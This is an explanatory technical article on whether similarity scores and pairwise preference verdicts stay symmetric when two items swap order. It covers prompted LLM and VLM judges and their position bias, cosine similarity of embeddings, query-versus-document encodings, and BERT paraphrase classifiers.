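# Symmetry of similarity scores from embeddings and from prompted models

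## Similarity scores, preference verdicts and what symmetry means

A similarity score is a number that expresses how alike two items are, such as two sentences, two photographs, or a photograph and a caption. Engineers use such scores to remove near-duplicates from a collection, rank search results and check a model's output against a reference answer. A score s is symmetric if s(a,b) = s(b,a) for every pair of items a and b. Whether a score is symmetric depends on the method that produces it, though most users would assume that it is.

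Developers commonly use a model to compare two items in one of two ways. The first uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or image. The model processes each item separately, and a formula then turns the two embeddings into a score. The usual formula is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is symmetric because swapping the embeddings changes neither product.

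The alternative is to put both items into a prompt. A generative language model, or a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text, receives instructions, item a and item b, and writes a number or a choice. A model used this way is a prompted judge, and an item's position in the prompt, first or second, is its slot. The judge processes both items in one sequence, which is called joint encoding, so its processing of one item can depend on the other and on which came first. No formula guarantees symmetry. In *PAIRBENCH*, Feizi, Rajeswar and colleagues (2025) had VLMs rate the similarity of image pairs from 1 to 10, and most failed to give exactly equal scores in the two orders.

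The expectation of symmetry comes from geometry, where similar items lie close together. A distance δ counts as a metric if it satisfies three axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0, so nothing is closer to an item than the item itself.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a).
- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c), so a detour never shortens the trip.

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) questioned whether human similarity judgments satisfy minimality, the triangle inequality and symmetry. People do not recognize every pair of identical stimuli as "same" equally often, which is hard to reconcile with minimality. In his example against the triangle inequality, Jamaica is like Cuba and Cuba is like Russia, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Tversky also pointed out that "a is like b" has a subject and a referent, and that people do not treat the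 two as interchangeable, as symmetry would require. They say that an ellipse is like a circle, but rarely that a circle is like an ellipse.

Order dependence is therefore not always a defect. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) proposes scoring two words by how often a classifier confuses one with the other, and lists the asymmetry of the result as an advantage over cosine because it allows for the asymmetry in human judgments. How much of one text reappears in another is also a directional question, so the answer may change when the texts are swapped. But if the prompt asks how alike two images are, swapping them doesn't change the question, so the score should stay the same.

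### Equal after a swap, or mirrored

Prompted judges are also asked which of two items is better, such as two answers to a question or two edits of a photograph. Their output, a preference verdict, needs a different test from a similarity score. When the items swap places, the verdict should still name the same item, so "first" should become "second", "second" should become "first", and a tie should stay a tie. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, write this as a mirror function m, with m(A) = B, m(B) = A and m(Tie) = Tie, where A and B are the two slots. They count a judge as stable on a pair when its verdict in the swapped order equals m applied to its original verdict.

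The same rule has numerical versions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats a verdict as a signed quantity and counts an inconsistency whenever the verdict after swapping the order is not the negative of the first. For judges that give probabilities, *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses the condition p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1, where p(a,b) is the probability that the judge prefers a to b when a comes first. The table below compares these requirements with the one for similarity scores.

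| Kind of output | With a first | With b first, if consistent | With b first, an inconsistent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Preference verdict | "first" | "second" | "first" |
| Preference verdict, tied | "tie" | "tie" | "first" |
| Probability that the first item wins | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Margin in favor of the first item | +2 | −2 | +1 |

Symmetry tests for similarity scores give wrong results on preference verdicts, and vice versa. If a judge answers "first" in both orders, it has chosen a once and b once, so its verdicts are inconsistent. This is position bias, a systematic preference for the item in one slot, but a test for equal outputs would record it as perfect stability. The opposite mistake is rarer but just as misleading. A script that requires the output to change after a swap will wrongly flag a similarity score that is 8 in both orders.

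### The average and half the difference

When the two orders give different similarity scores, it helps to split the scores into a part that doesn't depend on order and a part that measures the effect of order. The first is the average, [s(a,b) + s(b,a)]/2, and the second is half the difference, [s(a,b) − s(b,a)]/2. If s(a,b) = 8 and s(b,a) = 6, the average is 7 and the half-difference is 1. Adding the half-difference to the average gives 8, and subtracting it gives 6. Swapping the labels a and b leaves the average at 7 and changes the half-difference to −1.

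This works for any set of scores. Constantine and Gower (1978), in *Graphical Representation of Asymmetric Matrices*, start from the fact that every square table of numbers is the sum of a symmetric table, which holds the averages, and a skew-symmetric one, which holds the half-differences and changes sign when rows and columns are swapped. The sums of squares of these two tables also add up to that of the original. In the example, 8² + 6² = 100, of which the averages contribute 7² + 7² = 98 and the half-differences 1² + 1² = 2. That 2 percent matters on a scale where most of the interesting pairs score between 6 and 8.

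Averaging the scores from the two orders always produces a symmetric score, but it discards the half-differences. Constantine and Gower warned that these may be informative. Their simplest example is walking time between two places at different altitudes, where the trip down takes less time than the trip up and the average matches neither. With an image-similarity prompt, the half-differences are more likely to be an artifact, but an evaluator can't tell without computing them.

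For preference verdicts the same arithmetic applies with the roles reversed. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, code each verdict as a margin in favor of the first slot, from +2 for a strong win to −2 for a strong loss. A real preference for an item changes sign when that item moves to the second slot, while a preference for the slot itself does not. With q for the preference for the item and b for the slot bias, the two orders give

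v(forward) = q + b and v(reversed) = −q + b.

Half the difference between the two margins gives the preference q, and their average gives the bias b. A judge that returns +2 in one order and 0 when the items are swapped has q = 1 and b = 1, so it favors the item that came first in the original order and favors the first slot by the same amount. Averaging the margins as if they were similarity scores would leave only the bias. Flipping the sign of the reversed margin before averaging recovers the preference instead.

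Gondara and colleagues also isolate position bias more directly, by having the judge compare an answer with itself. Neither copy can be better, so any verdict other than a tie can only reflect position. The same method can't test whether similarity scores are symmetric, because swapping an item with its own copy leaves the prompt unchanged, and s(a,a) = s(a,a) holds for any score that does not vary at random.

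### What a constant bonus can and cannot do

A judge with a known position bias can still give symmetric similarity scores if the bias is of the simplest kind. Suppose the judge starts from a symmetric impression of likeness, t(a,b), and adds a fixed bonus k for whichever item is in the first slot. The score is t(a,b) + k in one order and t(b,a) + k in the other, and these are equal because t is symmetric. A swap test will therefore not detect the bias, but every score is too high by k, which matters for anyone using a fixed cutoff.

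A model from the psychology of similarity makes the condition for asymmetry exact. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes it as the additive similarity and bias model and credits it to Eric Holman's work of 1979. The directed similarity of i to j is

p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)],

where s is symmetric, r(i) is a term for the item in the first place, c(j) is a term for the item in the second, and F is any increasing function. If r and c are constants, the sum inside the brackets is the same in both orders, and so is the result. Letting the terms vary from item to item is still not enough. A vivid photograph might raise the score by one point in whichever slot it appears, and the total would again survive a swap. The two orders differ only if r(i) + c(j) differs from r(j) + c(i), which means that r − c must take different values for the two items.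 In words, the slots have to treat the items' properties differently.

A judge's score can depend on the order of the images even if the judge favors neither position. Suppose a judge starts at 10 and subtracts two points for each detail of the first image that is missing from the second, ignoring details that only the second image has. If image a has one detail that b lacks, and b has two that a lacks, the score is 10 − 2 = 8 with a first and 10 − 4 = 6 with b first. If each image had one detail that the other lacked, the scores would be equal, so an asymmetric judge can pass a swap test on pairs where both images have the same number of unmatched details.

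Preference verdicts have no such protection against a constant bonus, because only one competitor receives it. If a is better than b by half a point and the first slot carries a one-point bonus, a wins by 1.5 points when shown first but loses by 0.5 when shown second. If a were better by three points, it would win in both orders. The verdict flips with the order whenever the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus, so the bonus mainly affects close pairs.

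Real judges are less mechanical, and statisticians express the same idea with probabilities. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the probability that a judge picks the first-shown answer as σ(γx + β). Here x is that answer's lead in quality, γ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, β is a constant first-slot term, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. When the answers are equally good, x is zero and the probability depends only on β. One of the paper's examples is a judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, which corresponds to β of about 2.2. If a judge without this bias would pick answer a over answer b 73% of the time (γx = 1 when a is shown first), the biased judge picks a 96% of the time when a is shown first and 23% of the time when it is shown second. The first-shown answer therefore wins with probability 0.96 in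 one order and 0.77 in the other. These add up to 1.73, whereas a consistent judge's probabilities would add up to 1.

*DIAL* (2026) fits a separate order term for each judge and traces the use of such terms to work on paired comparisons that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. Estimating the term requires varying the display order. With a single order, a slightly better answer and an equally good one favored by its position produce the same verdict, so nobody can tell them apart.

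Given these results, position bias in a judge's preference verdicts is not evidence that its similarity scores are asymmetric, and getting the same similarity score in both orders does not show that the verdicts are free of position bias. An evaluator who needs both scores and verdicts has to run both tests.

### Why the same prompt has to run twice

Scores can also be asymmetric for a reason unrelated to order. A generative model usually draws each word or number from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. This variation is re-query noise. If a judge answers 6 or 8 with equal probability in either order, half of all swaps will give two different scores, and the 8 and 6 in the running example could come from such a judge. An order effect is the change that a swap causes beyond the variation produced by repeating the same prompt.

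Random variation between runs can also look like an order effect in preference verdicts. If a judge prefers a in 90% of runs regardless of order, two independent runs disagree about the winner with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A study that ran each order once would report that 18% of verdicts flipped when the order was swapped, even though order had no effect.

Sending the original order again shows how often the verdict changes through noise alone. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that repeating the prompt changed no verdict on 100 control pairs for any of four judges, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, so noise cannot account for those flips. Noise was higher for the image-edit judges that Huang and colleagues tested, where repeating identical queries reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, but it still did not explain most of the worst judge's 60.9% reversal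 rate under swapping. For numerical scores, several runs in each order provide the baseline. Scores of 8, 8, 7, 8 in one order and 6, 6, 7, 6 in the other suggest an order effect, but if both orders produce a similar mix of sixes and eights, there is little reason to suspect one.

The baseline is still necessary when the temperature, the parameter that controls how random the draws are, is set to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that this setting reduced inconsistency without eliminating it, and notes that batching and rounding on the provider's servers can still vary the output. The study ran 50 comparisons per question with each of two judges and reported that an average of 13.6% of verdicts departed from the majority. That figure combines noise with order effects, because the study randomized the display order from one run to the next. Under that design, a judge that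 always picked the first slot would choose each item about half the time, and so would appear random when verdicts were counted by item.

Conversely, repeating a comparison without swapping the order does not reveal position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge that always favors the first slot would have perfect test-retest reliability, the agreement of a judge with itself across repeated runs, despite having the largest possible position bias. Two judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this pattern, with reliability above 0.95 and a marked preference for one slot.

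## Cosine similarity of separately computed embeddings

With embeddings, nobody needs a swap test to establish symmetry, because it follows from the formula. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and b = (b₁, …, bₙ) is

cos(a,b) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + … + aₙ². The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

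Cosine similarity is symmetric here for two reasons. First, the encoder, the model that computes the embeddings, processes each item separately, so an item gets the same vector whatever it is compared with and whether it comes first or second. Second, multiplication gives the same product in either order, so swapping two vectors changes neither their dot product nor the product of their lengths. For example, a = (3,4) and b = (4,3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Swapping them gives 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and therefore the same similarity.

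This argument holds regardless of the encoder's quality and applies to both texts and images. Its first step does not hold for a prompted judge, which encodes the two items together. Developers can mistakenly do the same with an embedding model by sending both items as one input. Google's *Embeddings*, the documentation for its Gemini embedding models, warns that gemini-embedding-2 then returns a single combined embedding, which leaves no second embedding to compare it with.

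### Cosine distance and the angle

Search software often works with distances, and the usual "cosine distance" is 1 − cos(a,b). It is symmetric, but Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, points out that it is not a metric. For example, vectors at 0°, 45° and 90° violate the triangle inequality. The cosine distance from the first to the third is 1 − 0 = 1, but the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third are each about 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, for a sum of only 0.586.

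The angle, arccos(cos(a,b)), does not have this problem, because 45° + 45° = 90°. Both the angle and the straight-line distance, √(2 − 2cos(a,b)), are metrics on vectors of length 1. All three distances rank pairs in the same order, but a search index that uses the triangle inequality to skip candidates can skip items that belong in the results if it uses 1 − cos(a,b).

The triangle inequality for angles also limits what cosine can express. Schubert's version for similarities implies that if two embeddings each have a cosine of 0.9 with a third, their cosine with each other must be at least 0.9² − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62. In Tversky's example, if Jamaica and Russia each scored 0.9 with Cuba, they would have to score at least 0.62 with each other.

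### Separate encodings for queries and documents

A system that uses cosine can still give different scores in the two directions, as happens in search, where the system has to match a short query to a longer text that answers it. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls this an asymmetric task, because the two texts differ in length, structure and wording, and contrasts it with symmetric tasks such as checking whether two sentences are paraphrases. Google Cloud's *Choose an embeddings task type* gives the example query "Why is the sky blue?" and the answer "The scattering of sunlight causes the blue color". The two are not paraphrases, but a search engine should place them close together.

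Many embedding models therefore encode queries and documents differently, so that each item has two possible embeddings. If q(a) is the embedding of a as a query and d(a) its embedding as a document, the two directions give

s(a,b) = cos(q(a), d(b)) and s(b,a) = cos(q(b), d(a)).

Suppose item a has the embedding (1,0) as both query and document, while item b has (0.6,0.8) as a query and (0.8,0.6) as a document. These vectors have length 1, so their cosine is the dot product. With a as the query and b as the document, the score is 1×0.8 + 0×0.6 = 0.8. With b as the query and a as the document, it is 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 = 0.6. The cosine formula is symmetric, but swapping the roles changes b's embedding and therefore the score. One item with different embeddings in the two roles is enough to cause this.

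The difference can be just a few words that the developer adds before encoding. The table shows the formats that Google recommends for its model and those that *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a study of embedding compression, used for two other models.

| Model | Query in a search | Document in a search | Both texts in a similarity comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-embedding-2 | "task: search result", then the query | a "title" field and a "text" field | "task: sentence similarity", then the text |
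| E5-large | "query:" | "passage:" | "query:" |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | "search_query:" | "search_document:" | no prefix |

*Yalda-Embedding* (2026) describes a Persian search model that encodes queries and documents with the same network but adds the instruction "Given a web search query, retrieve relevant passages that answer the query" only to queries. The training objective is also directional. For each query in a batch, it rewards a high cosine with the matching document relative to the other documents. The developers left out the reverse term, which would have rewarded a high cosine between each document and its own query relative to the other queries.

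One reason to leave documents without an instruction is convenience. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) explains that they can then be indexed unmodified, without being tied to a particular task. Some systems go further and use different networks for queries and documents. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) pairs a small query encoder, which has to run while the user waits, with a larger one that processes the documents in advance.

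Search scores are meant to depend on direction, because b can answer a well without a answering b well. This becomes a problem when someone reuses search embeddings to measure how alike two texts are. Encoding both texts in the same format, as in the last column of the table, fixes it.

To check whether a pipeline is directional, a developer can embed each item as a query and as a document and compare the two vectors. If they are identical for every item, the scores must be symmetric. In *Gemini Embedding 2 Preview appears to ignore task_type*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user ran this check with `task_type`, the setting that is supposed to distinguish queries from documents. The two vectors were identical, both when the item was text and when it was an image. Google now tells developers in its documentation not to use `task_type` with gemini-embedding-2 and to write the task into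 the text instead. Code that still relied on the setting would appear to encode queries and documents differently, but its scores would be symmetric.

An instruction can change the vectors without having the intended effect. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Prompt Should Do More* that embedding models can fail to follow even simple search instructions when the test includes query-side distractors. They suspect that the usual training setup is responsible, and adding such distractors to the training data improved results substantially.

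### Nearest neighbors need not be mutual

Nearest-neighbor relations can still be asymmetric when every score is symmetric. Suppose the embeddings a, b and c lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 30° and 40°. The cosine is 0.87 between a and b, 0.98 between b and c, and 0.77 between a and c. The nearest neighbor of a is b, but the nearest neighbor of b is c. An item's rank in a list also depends on the scores of the other items, and c scores higher with b than with a.

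*CAESAR* (2026) describes a method for clustering embeddings that links two items only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbors. The paper treats one-way neighbors as unreliable and notes that they are especially common in dense regions. If an item has no mutual neighbors, the method uses its single closest neighbor instead.

In large collections, a few items, known as hubs, can be the nearest neighbors of many queries, while others hardly ever appear. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, attribute this partly to embeddings clustering in a narrow region. Items near the center of the cluster are close to everything else, so they appear in the nearest-neighbor lists of many items that do not appear in theirs.

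A common correction makes the score itself asymmetric. The inverted softmax, which Pan and colleagues analyze, ranks targets for a query i by S(i,j) + h(j), where S is the cosine and h(j) is lower for targets that are close to many queries. This has the same form as the additive similarity and bias model that Johannesson describes, with a bias term for the second item only. If a and b have a cosine of 0.8, and h is −0.1 for a and −0.3 for b, the score is 0.5 when a is the query and 0.7 when b is. Pan and colleagues' own method also adds a term for the query, but this term does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every target.

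### Symmetry does not make a score valid

Symmetry does not guarantee that cosine measures similarity in a meaningful sense. A formula that returned 0.5 for every pair of items would be symmetric but useless. Researchers have found several ways in which cosine can fail to measure similarity.

Word frequency is one factor that can affect cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that computes an embedding for each word in its context. Their first test used pairs of sentences containing the same word, sometimes with the same meaning and sometimes with different meanings, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of the word's two embeddings was above 0.8, a threshold chosen on training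 data. Among the tenth of the examples with the most frequent words, people judged that 54% of pairs had the same meaning, but the cosine test counted only 25%.

The underestimate persisted when Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of meanings a word has, and it also appeared for pairs of different words in a second dataset. Their explanation is that BERT's embeddings of a frequent word spread over a larger region, so fewer of them fall close enough to a given vector to count as similar. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine did little to correct for this, raising the share of variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

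Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, argue that in the linear models behind some recommender systems, rescaling the embeddings can change their cosine similarity without changing the model's predictions. Such a model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings. Suppose a user has the embedding (1,1) and two films have (1,1) and (1,−1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0. If the first number in every film's embedding is multiplied by 3 and the first number in every user's is divided by 3, the user becomes (1/3,1) and the films become (3,1) and (3,−1). The predictions are still 2 and 0, but the cosine between the films is now 0.8. Dividing the films' first numbers by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8, again with the same predictions.

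Since the model makes the same predictions in all three cases, the training data can't be used to tell which cosine is right. Whether training determines a single scaling depends on regularization, a penalty on large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item embeddings, the scaling remains arbitrary, and one permitted choice can give every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each set of embeddings separately, the scaling is unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether it gives good similarities. They proved their result only for linear models, but expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

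*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from how people train the embeddings, not from cosine. If training forces every embedding to have length 1, no dimension can be stretched, because stretching would change the lengths. Many current embedding models meet this condition, including Yalda-Embedding, which scales its embeddings to length 1 before computing the training objective. Bouhsine concedes that the warning holds for recommender systems trained on plain dot products and for embeddings rescaled to length 1 only after training, when arbitrary stretching has already distorted the angles.

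Bouhsine's proof has a gap, though it probably matters little in practice. Scaled to length 1, the two films are (0.71,0.71) and (0.71,−0.71). Stretching the first dimension and shrinking the second can turn them into (0.95,0.32) and (0.95,−0.32), which also have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. If there are many items pointing in varied directions, no such rescaling would preserve all their lengths. Steck and colleagues had already suggested training on cosine as a remedy, so their disagreement with Bouhsine is mainly about how far their warning extends. Bouhsine's reply establishes only that the cosine is unique, which doesn't necessarily make it a good one.

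Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested how well cosine performs by comparing 19 formulas on 19 encoders and seven datasets. Each formula was judged by the rank correlation between its scores and the datasets' similarity labels. On the ten encoders whose embeddings vary fairly evenly across dimensions, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.001. On the other nine, where a few directions account for much of the variation, the best alternative beat it by 0.055. The formulas that did best on these nine limit the influence of a few large numbers, for example by comparing the rank order of the numbers in the two embeddings. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine improved enough to close most of the gap.

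These results partly support Bouhsine's defense. Cosine worked well on most of the encoders trained for it, though not on one of them, E5-Mistral. It also worked well on multilingual BERT, which had no such training. Parupudi concludes that the shape of the embeddings matters more than the training objective, and suggests checking what share of the total variance the most variable dimension holds. In this study, the encoders on which cosine did poorly were those with a share above 1%.

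Although cosine is the best available formula, it may not measure what a user wants. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) checked whether a scientific paper's nearest neighbor by cosine belonged to the same community of papers that cite one another. For the best of four current embedding models, the nearest neighbor was in the same narrow community only 50.6% of the time. Reranking keyword search results by citation counts reached 59.6%. The cosine neighbors often shared a broad topic with the query paper but not its specific question.

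Text length is another source of error. Several studies found a higher average cosine between texts by writers who used AI suggestions, and concluded that these writers produce more similar texts. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) challenges this use of cosine, and cites earlier findings that embeddings get closer together as texts get longer. A difference in length could therefore be mistaken for a difference in originality. A swap test would not detect any of these errors.

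### Recovering direction from representations

A symmetric score can't reproduce human judgments that depend on order. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, showed people one pair of words, then another, and asked how similar the two relationships were on a scale from 1 to 7. They collected about 50 ratings in each order for each of 500 comparisons. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 comparisons, when chance would have produced about 25.

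In one case, people gave an average rating of 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", but 2.36 in the reverse order. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first order brings to mind that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and the same relation fits an exhausted person and running. Starting with "exhausted : run" may instead suggest that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry. A symmetric score can do no better than 3.56, the average of the two ratings, which misses each by 1.2 points.

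Embeddings can still provide a directional score with a measure other than cosine. *Rethinking Word Similarity* introduced one such method, Word Confusion. It trains a classifier on BERT embeddings of a chosen set of words, such as "red", "green" and "blue", to identify which word each embedding came from. To compare "burgundy" with these three colors, it gives the classifier an embedding of "burgundy" and reads off the probability of each color. A high probability for "red" means the classifier tends to confuse "burgundy" with "red".

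The result is directional because the classifier receives one word as an embedding and has the other as a possible answer. It is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat", which matches the common intuition that a cat is more like an animal than an animal is like a cat. The scores also depend on which words are possible answers, since their probabilities must add up to 1.

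Word Confusion's scores had rank correlations of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44 with three standard collections of human ratings, compared with 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39 for cosine. These collections have a single rating for each pair of words, so they test how well a method measures closeness but not whether it gets the direction right.

Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, tested direction itself, using experiments in which people see one word and name another that comes to mind. If P(b|a) is the share of people who answer b when shown a, the log asymmetry ratio is

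LAR(a;b) = log P(b|a) − log P(a|b).

Suppose 40% of people shown "cat" answer "animal", and 10% of those shown "animal" answer "cat". The log ratio is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.39, and swapping the words gives −1.39. A log ratio of 0 means the association is equally strong both ways.

Zhang and colleagues computed the same ratio from language models and compared it with the human data. For older models that give each word one fixed embedding, they converted the dot products into weights and divided each weight by the total for all candidates to get a probability. The probabilities can differ by direction even if the raw scores are symmetric. Suppose the pair a and b has a weight of 4, the other candidates for a have a total weight of 4, and those for b have a total of 12. Then P(b|a) is 4/8 = 0.5, but P(a|b) is 4/16 = 0.25. For BERT, they took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words, hid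 one of them and averaged the probability that BERT assigned to the hidden word.

On about 30,000 word pairs from the largest association dataset, the average rank correlation with the human ratios was 0.05 for word2vec, an early embedding model, and 0.49 for the larger version of BERT. Word2vec learns two embeddings for each word, one for the word itself and one for the word as context for other words, though most users keep only the first. Using both allows the score to depend on the order of the two words, as separate embeddings do for queries and documents, and it raised word2vec's correlation to 0.27.

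The three human datasets correlated with one another at 0.59 to 0.68 on the largest group of word pairs, where BERT reached 0.50 to 0.55. But word association differs from similarity, since "bank" may bring "money" to mind even though the two are not alike.

BERT did well on direction but poorly on closeness. Zhang and colleagues combined its two probabilities into a symmetric score by taking the square root of their product. On one standard collection, the larger BERT's scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings, compared with 0.74 for word2vec, which had done very poorly on direction.

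## Paraphrase models that read both sentences together

Two sentences are paraphrases if they have the same meaning, regardless of their order. A model that detects paraphrases should therefore give the same answer when the sentences are swapped. If the answer changes, it must be wrong in one of the two orders, so paraphrase detection is a good test of joint encoding.

Developers usually detect paraphrases with BERT by giving it both sentences in one sequence, with a separator between them, and training a small classifier on its output to label the pair "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase". They give up guaranteed symmetry for accuracy, since the model can compare the sentences word by word.

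### Reversed pairs and identical sentences

Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, measured how much symmetry is lost when a model reads both sentences together. They fine-tuned BERT (continued its training on labeled examples) with each pair in only one order, then reversed the test pairs and counted the labels that changed.

The largest dataset had about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. PAWS contained questions with some words swapped, so two questions could share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. The others were MRPC, with 5,801 pairs of sentences from news articles, and a collection of tweets that link to the same page.

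| Training data | Test data | Labels that changed after reversal | Identical sentences labeled "not a paraphrase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Quora | 3.70% | 2.40% |
| Quora | PAWS | 2.66% | 7.36% |
| Quora and PAWS | Quora and PAWS | 4.0% | 0.54% |
| MRPC | MRPC | 8.46% | 0% |
| Tweets | Tweets | 7.08% | 0% |

The classifier makes no random draws when it labels a pair, so random variation between repeated queries can't explain these changes. On MRPC, these changes imply an average error rate of at least 4.23% across the two orders. A simpler model that computed the cosine between word counts changed no labels, but it was right on only 65% of the Quora pairs, compared with 90% for BERT.

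The model trained only on Quora has the lowest figure in the table, but that doesn't make it reliable, since it was right on just 33% of the PAWS pairs. It gave nearly all of them high scores, apparently because the sentences shared so many words, so reversing the sentence order rarely changed the label.

The last column shows results for each sentence paired with itself, which tests minimality, another of the metric axioms, rather than symmetry. In a related test on Quora, 31% of paraphrase pairs got a higher score than the first sentence paired with itself. Cosine can't fail this way, because the cosine of any embedding with itself is 1. Adding identical pairs to the Quora training data eliminated the errors on identical sentences. Order dependence and errors on identical sentences seem to be separate problems, since the models with the most order-dependent labels classified every identical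 pair correctly.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on both orders of each Quora pair, which roughly halved the share of labels that changed with the order. For the tweets, they attribute part of the problem to the training data, in which some sentences appeared almost a hundred times in the first position.

### A penalty for disagreement

Training on both orders doesn't guarantee symmetry because it treats them as two separate examples. The model gets credit for the right label in each order, but none for giving the same probability in both. Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, added a term that penalizes the difference:

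L = CE(y, p(a,b)) + CE(y, p(b,a)) + λ·D(p(a,b) ‖ p(b,a)).

Here p(a,b) gives the model's probabilities for the two labels when a comes first. CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. D measures how far apart the model's probabilities for the two orders are, and λ sets the weight of D.

One of Kumar and Joshi's choices for D was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the probability of "paraphrase" is 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The penalty captures this difference, which a count of changed labels would miss because the label is the same in both orders. KL divergence is itself asymmetric, and swapping the two orders gives 0.31. They also tried the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which is symmetric.

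They raised λ from 0 to 100 during training, so that the model learned to classify before the penalty became strong. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would avoid the penalty for disagreement but be useless. The table shows their results for BERT. The model without the penalty was also trained on both sentence orders.

| Dataset | Same label in both orders: no penalty / KL / JS | Accuracy: no penalty / KL / JS |
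|---|---|---|
| Quora | 96.6% / 99.3% / 98.9% | 89.5% / 87.1% / 89.7% |
| PAWS | 96.0% / 98.1% / 98.1% | 91.1% / 88.0% / 90.5% |
| MRPC | 91.1% / 97.7% / 96.9% | 78.3% / 73.0% / 76.6% |

The gap between the probabilities for the two orders shrank even more. On MRPC, its root mean square fell from about 0.13 to 0.02 with the KL penalty. Kumar and Joshi report no significant loss of accuracy, but the MRPC test set had only 366 pairs, too few to rule out that the 5.3-point drop was real. The JS penalty looks like the better choice, since it kept most of the accuracy and made the model nearly as consistent.

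They also examined 30 pairs from each dataset whose labels had changed with the order. In 26 of the 30 Quora pairs, the differences included additional details, a changed pronoun or both. In MRPC, the most common difference was missing details, in 13 of the 30 pairs. This pattern resembles the behavior of the hypothetical judge that subtracts points only for details of the first item that the second lacks.

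The penalty is harmful if the order of the texts matters in the next task. When Kumar and Joshi retrained the KL model to decide whether one text answers or implies another, its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 71.2% on one dataset and from 63.0% to 51.6% on another, close to guessing. They reject averaging the two orders' scores because it hides the model's mistakes without correcting them. But averaging guarantees symmetry, while 2.3% of the KL model's predicted labels on MRPC still depended on order.

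Both studies are dated because they used small classifiers, and developers can now ask a generative model instead. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2024 this way on 1,725 MRPC pairs. Swapping the sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.74 to 0.72, while GPT-4o mini's stayed at 0.67. These results are weak evidence about symmetry, because F1 barely changes if about as many answers become right as become wrong. The paper does not report how many individual answers changed.

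### How order enters BERT

BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector. Each layer updates these vectors through attention, which gives every token a weighted mix of information from the others. Attention runs in both directions, so tokens in sentence a can draw on sentence b, and vice versa.

The order of the two sentences changes the input to BERT's first layer. BERT adds one vector to each token for its position in the sequence and another for its segment, the first or second sentence. Suppose sentence b has seven tokens. If sentence a comes first, its first token is at position 1, after an opening marker, and belongs to segment one. If b comes first, the same token follows b's seven tokens and a separator, so it is at position 9 and belongs to segment two. The classifier uses the final vector of the opening marker, which is computed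 from different inputs in the two cases.

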